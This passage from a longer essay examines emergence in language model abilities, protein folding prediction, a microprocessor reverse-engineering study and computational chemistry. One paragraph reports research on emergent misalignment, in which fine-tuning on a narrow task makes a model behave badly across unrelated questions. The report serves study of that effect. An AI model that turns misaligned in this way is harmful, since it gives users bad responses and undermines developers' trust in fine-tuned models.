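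Most people who use a language model want to know whether it can add, translate or answer a medical question, not what its loss is. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities, which they called *emergent*, were absent from smaller models and appeared abruptly in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted them by extending the trend from the smaller models.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

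Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring can cause such jumps. A sum counts as right only if every digit is right. Suppose each answer has four digits and the model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. We can then work backwards from the scores:

| Parameters | Whole answers right | Digits right, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 32% |
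| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

Accuracy on individual digits improves much more steadily than accuracy on whole answers. The last step is also a thirteenfold increase in model size, so results from these three models cannot show how abrupt the change was.

A user still needs the whole answer to be right, so the improvement from 8 to 80 per cent is real. Schaeffer challenges the claim that nobody could have predicted it. A forecaster who can extend the trend in accuracy on single digits to 95 per cent can raise that figure to the fourth power and predict a score of about 80 per cent.

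Some jumps remain when the score is changed. Schaeffer's group found that 8 per cent of the most abrupt tasks in a large collection stayed abrupt, according to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025). Havlík describes a study by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues in which models did no better than guessing on certain tasks until their loss fell below a threshold, even with scores that can change smoothly.

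In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how often scores follow a smooth law, using 46 tasks from an earlier study. They found a simple relation between loss and score for 18 tasks, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, scores jumped, got worse as the loss improved, changed direction, scattered widely or showed no trend.

The result can also depend on which text researchers use to measure the loss. When Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on web pages, models trained on one collection of text seemed to improve faster on one question-answering task, but when they measured it on computer code, models trained on a different collection seemed to.

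Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and at least three behaved differently there. Scores on a common-sense test changed direction in the first study but followed a smooth law in the second, where the test had more answer choices. Another test showed no trend in the second study because the models there covered too narrow a range of losses. The 39 per cent figure is therefore not a general success rate for forecasts, but it does show that developers have to check each task before relying on a smooth law.

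### Training the same network again

Graphs of ability against size usually include one trained network at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each size, starting from different random weights, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers fairly well and one that mostly could not.

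No network succeeded below a minimum size. Above it, the share of successful networks grew gradually, but the most common score jumped. Suppose the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. About one in five people who trained a single network at each size would see failures at the three smallest sizes and successes at the two largest. They might conclude that the ability appears at the fourth size, although the chance of success rises by the same 20 percentage points at every step.

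The two groups were still visible when the researchers used a measure that changes smoothly, the error on the worst part of each answer, so the scoring did not create them.

Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of a finished model with half a billion parameters and reset some of the last layers in each. They then trained each copy further on news articles and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 per cent of this text, some copies scored close to zero because they never learned to answer in the required format. Others scored at least 25 per cent, about what guessing would give. Copies of a model three times as large consistently scored at least 25 per cent.

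However, the copies' losses on the training text formed a single smooth group, so copies with almost identical losses can have quite different abilities. The average ability may also not match any copy's ability, just as the insurance company's average risk of 1 per cent matched neither the risk in a normal year nor the risk in an epidemic year.

In another experiment, networks were trained to turn statements into questions. "The dog that can bark will sleep" should become "Will the dog that can bark sleep?", which requires finding the main verb. A network that moves the first auxiliary verb instead would begin with "Can". The training questions fitted both rules. With one mixture of training sentences, most six-layer networks used the correct rule on every test sentence, while some got every one wrong. As with the counting and difference networks, examples that fit both rules cannot show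 which one a network has learned.

Tiny differences at the start can change the outcome. Havlík cites an experiment in which changing one starting weight by about a ten-billionth could affect the result as much as choosing all the weights afresh. Researchers know less about how much the abilities of the largest models vary, because nobody trains them hundreds of times. Larger networks succeeded more consistently in the addition and multiple-choice experiments, but in the grammar experiment the smaller networks all scored around 70 per cent and only larger ones split between the two rules.

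### Is "emergence" the right word?

In the study of complex systems, a property counts as emergent only if it allows a coarse-graining, a shorter description that still predicts what the system does, and the property need not appear suddenly. Krakauer and colleagues object to calling an ability emergent merely because it appears suddenly or surprises people. Nobody would call it emergence when a computer program starts working only after the programmer adds the last line.

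They also distinguish "knowledge-out" systems, such as water, from "knowledge-in" systems, such as organisms and language models. Water's complicated behaviour comes from identical molecules that follow simple rules. Training adjusts each weight of a language model separately, using a vast amount of text that already contains facts and methods. A model's ability may therefore come largely from the text, and we cannot tell from test scores alone whether the network has formed a simpler description of its own.

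One possible case is a transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence incomplete, partly because another study described this representation as a large collection of rules of thumb.

Havlík agrees that sudden jumps do not define emergence. If people had only ever built large networks, he argues, nobody would know that small ones lacked an ability, but the ability would still need an explanation. He nevertheless concludes that the abilities of language models are emergent, because they belong to the whole network and nobody can deduce them from the behaviour of single neurons. He suggests that training a network may be the only way to find out what it will learn, which would be a form of weak emergence.

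The first reason is not enough. No single transistor can add two long numbers, so it would also make a pocket calculator's arithmetic emergent. The second is too sweeping, since Nanda and colleagues worked out how their small network adds by examining its weights and neurons. That network arguably meets Krakauer and colleagues' definition of emergence, because five circles describe most of its calculation. This definition is also more useful for forecasting, since anyone who finds a shorter description that works can use it to make predictions.

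### What an average leaves out

The loss is a good guide to how much a larger network or more text will improve predictions on average, and it can also help developers choose between designs. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same text have similar abilities if their losses are equal, even if their sizes and designs differ. A developer can therefore choose the design that reaches a given loss with less computation, without knowing which abilities come with that loss. The experiments with repeated training show exceptions to this pattern.

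A smooth loss can also hide a large change in one ability. Suppose the answers to sums make up one word in 10,000 of a text, and a model's loss on those words falls from 3 to almost zero. Its overall loss falls by only 0.0003, much less than the 0.02 that separated the two formulas. Someone who asks a language model for a sum needs that particular answer, unlike a driver, who never needs to know what one molecule is doing.

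Developers often *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on a narrow task could make a model behave badly on a wide range of other questions. They knew every training example and could have listed every weight change, but they had not expected this result from either.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage is broad but affects some questions more than others. For one narrow task, they varied how the learning rate changed during training, looking for a model that learned the task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example, so in this case the bad behaviour does not seem to have been an unlucky result of one training run. Activations inside the model before fine-tuning, however, partly predicted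 how well it would behave on each test question afterwards, even though nobody had explained what those activations meant.

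## Is predicting a system the same as understanding it?

In the study of proteins, prediction is much further ahead of explanation. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In the early 1960s the American biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded an enzyme in a test tube and found that it could refold by itself. The order of the amino acids therefore determines the shape, at least for proteins like this one. But for decades afterwards nobody could reliably work out the shape from the order.

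### Levinthal's count

In the late 1960s the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein cannot reach its folded shape by passing through every possible shape. If each link in a chain of 100 can take three shapes, the whole chain has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. At ten trillion shapes a second, going through them all would take more than 10²⁷ years, but many proteins fold in less than a second. Levinthal concluded that something must guide the folding.

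In his count, a chain with 99 links right is no closer to the goal than a chain with none right. Robert Zwanzig and colleagues showed in 1992 that even a modest preference for the right shape at each link greatly shortens the search. With no preference, each link is right a third of the time, and the chance that all 100 are right is one in 5 × 10⁴⁷. If each link is right 80 per cent of the time, the chance is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about one in five billion. At ten trillion tries a second, five billion tries take about half a millisecond. Dials that click help Simon's burglar in the same way.

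The preferences must also be mostly compatible. In a spin glass they conflict, and they probably would in a random chain of amino acids too, giving it many different shapes of nearly equal energy. In 1987 Joseph Bryngelson and Peter Wolynes proposed that natural proteins fold well because evolution has selected chains with unusually few such conflicts.

By the 1990s, physicists had a good general explanation of how proteins can fold so fast, but they could not use it to predict the shape of a given protein.

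### Predicting the shape without following the folding

DeepMind largely solved that problem for single proteins in 2020 with a neural network called AlphaFold 2. In a blind test on structures that experimenters had not yet published, it typically placed the backbone atoms to within about 1 ångström, while the next best method was off by nearly 3 ångströms.

AlphaFold starts by searching databases for related proteins in other organisms. Suppose two positions in the chain touch and attract each other because one is positively charged and the other negatively charged. If a mutation reverses the first charge, the protein works best when another mutation reverses the second, so the two positions tend to change together across many species. If each position is positive in half of the related proteins, but the two are almost never positive together, they probably touch.

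Two positions in a protein can also change together without touching each other, because both touch a third position. Before AlphaFold, researchers separated direct from indirect links with pairwise maximum entropy models, the same kind that neuroscientists fitted to activity in the retina. AlphaFold's network learned from about 170,000 known structures how to turn these patterns of change into atomic coordinates. It can also use the known structure of a similar protein as a guide.

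None of this follows the chain as it folds. In 2011, a group led by David Shaw used a supercomputer built for the purpose to simulate 12 small proteins folding under the forces between their atoms. Each step covered a few million-billionths of a second, so simulating a thousandth of a second took hundreds of billions of steps. Their method shows how a protein folds as well as its final shape, but it is far too slow for most proteins.

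### Has the network learned the physics?

A network trained on structures might have learned something about the forces that produce them. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found some evidence for this in 2022. They gave AlphaFold 2 a sequence and a candidate structure, but no related sequences, and the program's confidence in its output was a good indicator of whether the candidate was nearly correct. They suggested that the network had learned a rough measure of a structure's energy. In their account, it needs the evolutionary information in related sequences mainly to get past Levinthal's search problem, by finding roughly the right structure to refine.

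Later tests of AlphaFold were less favourable. In 2024 Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues used it to generate hundreds of thousands of predictions for proteins that switch between two folds. It found both folds for about a third of the proteins that were probably in its training data, but for only one of seven that were not.

In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs, which predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together. One test used an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. The researchers changed the amino acids lining the binding pocket to glycine, which removes most of what holds ATP in place, and then to phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should block the pocket. The programs still tended to put ATP where it sits in the natural enzyme. The researchers compared these predictions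 with what chemists would expect, not with measurements on the altered enzymes, but it is fairly safe to expect that ATP won't fit in a blocked pocket.

In another 2025 study, Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested the programs on 2,600 structures of proteins with bound molecules, all released after the programs' training cutoff. The programs were less accurate on structures that were less like their training data. These tests concern binding, which is harder to predict than the fold of one protein, and a network can have learned some physics and still rely on memorized examples. But someone who understood why ATP binds would expect it to stop binding when the pocket is full.

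### A chip with nothing hidden

Neuroscientists often hope that better data will lead to understanding. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested that hope on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran Atari's games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed all its 3,510 transistors and their connections. Jonas and Kording could record every transistor at every moment, remove any of them, and repeat each experiment exactly. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and applied the methods that neuroscientists use on brains.

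| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games; others stopped only some | No transistor is specific to a game |
| Compare activity with the brightness of the screen | Some transistors were strongly "tuned" to brightness | Those transistors do not directly set it |
| Average the activity of each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms play no part in the calculation |
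| Reduce all the activity to a few patterns | Some patterns matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | These signals are real, but they do not explain how the chip computes |

The removal experiment could easily mislead. Suppose one game adds numbers that require carrying a one, and another game never does. Removing a transistor that handles the carry stops the first game but not the second. An experimenter who knew only this might call it the transistor for the first game, although it performs a step in arithmetic that thousands of programs use.

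Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found interesting structure in the data but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information. More data would not have helped, because they already had all of it. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, on his website, Jonas describes the aim as highlighting deficiencies in the "understanding" that such methods give.

A chip is arguably a poor model of a brain. Its transistors are nearly all alike, a clock keeps them in step, and what they do depends on the program in memory. Brains have many kinds of cells, some with fairly specialised jobs. Engineers understand the chip by grouping transistors into logic gates, and gates into larger units such as adders. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy like this. If it doesn't, neuroscientists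 might fail to find one even with good methods.

The objection limits what the experiment shows about brains, but it doesn't show that the methods are reliable. As the chip shows, a neuroscientist who finds a cell tuned to brightness needs some further reason to think that the tuning matters. Jonas and Kording blame the methods only "when used naïvely". Removing parts works much better as a test of a specific explanation. Before Nanda and colleagues removed circles from their addition network, for example, they already had an explanation which predicted that the network would then fail.

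### Chemists who lose to their computers

The theoretical chemists Roald Hoffmann and Jean-Paul Malrieu have spent their careers doing calculations, and in 2020 they argued that calculation and understanding were becoming separate in their own subject. Hoffmann had reason to take simulation seriously. His group once looked for the structure of silane, SiH₄, at more than a million times atmospheric pressure. They tried about 13 arrangements based on their knowledge of similar compounds, and published the best. Soon afterwards Chris Pickard and Richard Needs found a more stable one with a program that started from random arrangements. Hoffmann and Malrieu report that whenever Hoffmann's group and such programs have disagreed, the programs have found the better structure.

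The program found the best structure, but Hoffmann could still compare it with diborane, a compound that chemists know well. Pairs of hydrogen atoms form bridges between the structure's silicon atoms, much as they do between the two boron atoms in diborane. This comparison, which the search had not produced, helps a chemist see why the structure holds together.

Hoffmann proposes two working tests of understanding. People who understand a quantity know which physical effects contribute to it and roughly how much each contributes. They can also roughly predict the result of a reliable calculation before it is done. Hoffmann and Malrieu illustrate the first test with a wet towel. Anyone who understands drying knows that wringing out the towel, sunshine and wind matter, and that shining a torch on it does not.

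In a harder example, a researcher calculates a molecule's dipole moment so accurately that experimenters have to correct their measurement. A colleague then asks whether the dipole moment would rise or fall if a nitro group replaced one of the hydrogens. Hoffmann and Malrieu say that if the researcher has to go back to the computer to find out, neither he nor the computer understands the molecule.

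A faster computer makes this example less clear. One neural network learned 14 properties of molecules from 5,000 examples. It took a day to train and then needed a tenth of a second for each new molecule. With a program like that, the researcher could answer his colleague's question almost at once, for this substitution and a thousand others. He would have predictions for changed conditions, which are a large part of what we want from understanding. But he would lack the short explanation, which is that nitro groups pull electrons towards themselves, so the answer depends mainly on which way the molecule's charge is already shifted. A student can learn that in a minute and apply it to molecules on which nobody has trained a network.

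So the two tests do not fully separate understanding from prediction. Someone who can make many rough predictions with little effort does well on both, while a simulation makes one precise prediction at a time. The disagreement is over whether chemists will still want rough predictions once precise ones take little effort. Hoffmann (1998), in *Qualitative thinking in the age of modern computational chemistry*, was already arguing that they need them. He and Malrieu also reject the suggestion that some phenomena have too many competing causes for anyone to explain, since someone may yet find a pattern where others saw chaos. This is more a hope than an argument, though the history of superconductivity gives it some support.

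Chemists can understand one compound without being able to predict whether a similar one is stable. At high pressure, sodium and chlorine can form compounds such as NaCl₃, which break the bonding rules taught in school. Hoffmann and Malrieu explain NaCl₃ as a sodium ion beside a row of three chlorine atoms that share a negative charge, like the three iodine atoms in triiodide. But they say they cannot tell from this explanation whether NaCl₄ is stable, and that finding out takes a good computer program. They conclude that chemistry needs both understanding and computation.

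Sometimes the idea even comes from a program. The two chemists searched for cases where people had learned new chemistry from machine learning and found only two that they thought were free of hype. In one, researchers used a program to find which features of a form of silicon trap electric charge. It picked out places where one hydrogen atom bonds to two silicon atoms, which the researchers had not considered likely. A chemist could then try to explain why those places trap charge.

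### Emergence as a name for missing shortcuts

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau called a property of a whole weakly emergent if simulation is the only way to derive it from the rules for the parts and the external conditions. One of his examples is the R-pentomino, a pattern of five live cells in the Game of Life. It grows, breaks up and scatters debris, then settles down after 1,103 steps. Anyone can find that number by applying the rule step by step, but nobody knows another way to get it.

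This definition excludes many things, such as a planet's position next year, which an astronomer can calculate from a formula. It also avoids Broad's idea of properties that even his archangel could not deduce. Its weakness is the word "only". Proofs that no shortcut exists are rare, so people often call something weakly emergent when they mean that nobody has found a shortcut.

Even a property correctly labelled weakly emergent may be predictable. Suppose physicists could derive a protein's shape from the forces between its atoms only by simulating the folding, which would make the shape weakly emergent. AlphaFold could still predict the shape, because it relies on other proteins whose shapes or sequences biologists already know instead of deriving the shape from those forces. Schmickl likewise used earlier runs of the Game of Life to forecast the density of living cells where models based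 on the game's rule had failed.

### Does the word explain anything?

In his 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence*, Yudkowsky objected to using "emergence" as an explanation in itself. He accepted saying that one thing emerges from another if a specific model follows. For example, chemistry arises from interactions between atoms, and physicists have a detailed theory of those interactions. But he argued that learning that intelligence is "emergent" doesn't help anyone make new predictions about minds. He suggested deleting the word "emergent" from a sentence and checking whether its meaning changes.

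A companion essay, *Say Not "Complexity"*, applies the objection to another word. A student had told Yudkowsky that an artificial intelligence would need "complexity" to work out how to solve a Rubik's Cube. Yudkowsky replied that this made no outcome more likely than any other. They later agreed to say "magic" whenever they reached a step they could not explain, since nobody would mistake that for an explanation. Yudkowsky accepted that complexity has exact meanings in mathematics and is often worth thinking about.

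Some readers thought Yudkowsky's criticism of emergence went too far. *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* argues that "consciousness is an emergent phenomenon" says more than "consciousness is a phenomenon", because it claims that consciousness arises from parts that lack it. *Is Emergence Magic?* objects that Yudkowsky answered weak versions of the idea instead of its leading defenders. It describes an exchange in which a reader offered superconductivity and ferromagnetism as perfect examples of emergence. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that their absence was also an example, which was his complaint about the term.

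The reader had a better case than this reply allows, and Yudkowsky is too hasty in rejecting emergence as a way to classify phenomena. Physicists can explain the ordinary resistance of a metal fairly well by treating its electrons as independent and adding up what each one does, but they can't explain superconductivity that way. A definition of emergence based on this difference would apply to superconductivity and not to ordinary resistance, as Bedau's applies to the R-pentomino and not to a planet. Yudkowsky is right, though, that the label is not an explanation. Superconductivity occurs because electrons form pairs and the pairs act together, and a physicist who knows this learns nothing more from hearing that the effect is emergent.

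### Putting "combinatorial complexity" to the same test

"Combinatorial complexity" could fail in the same way. If a biologist says only that a cell is hard to predict because of its combinatorial complexity, we learn only that the cell has many possible states. The 6502 also has many possible states, and engineers understand it well. Its transistors have 2³⁵¹⁰ combinations of on and off, a number with more than a thousand digits. Similarly, anyone who considered only Levinthal's count of 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes would have predicted that proteins never fold.

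The phrase is much more informative when it comes with an account of which combinations matter. For the protein with ten phosphorylation sites, they matter because the sites affect each other. This explanation can be tested, since removing the dependence between the sites should remove the difficulty, even though the protein would have exactly as many forms as before. Feret and colleagues could likewise say beforehand what kind of new rule would invalidate their reduction.

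The same test identifies bad uses of the idea. Koch's Bell numbers fail it because they don't help biologists find where they could save work. In the worm, the main problem was missing measurements, so someone who blamed the number of possible brain states would have looked for the wrong remedy.

At best, the phrase explains why a modeller has trouble, not what the cell does. It explains why the model of the allergic reaction needs so many species, but not why a few of them hold most of the active Syk. Faeder and colleagues had to run the model to find that out.
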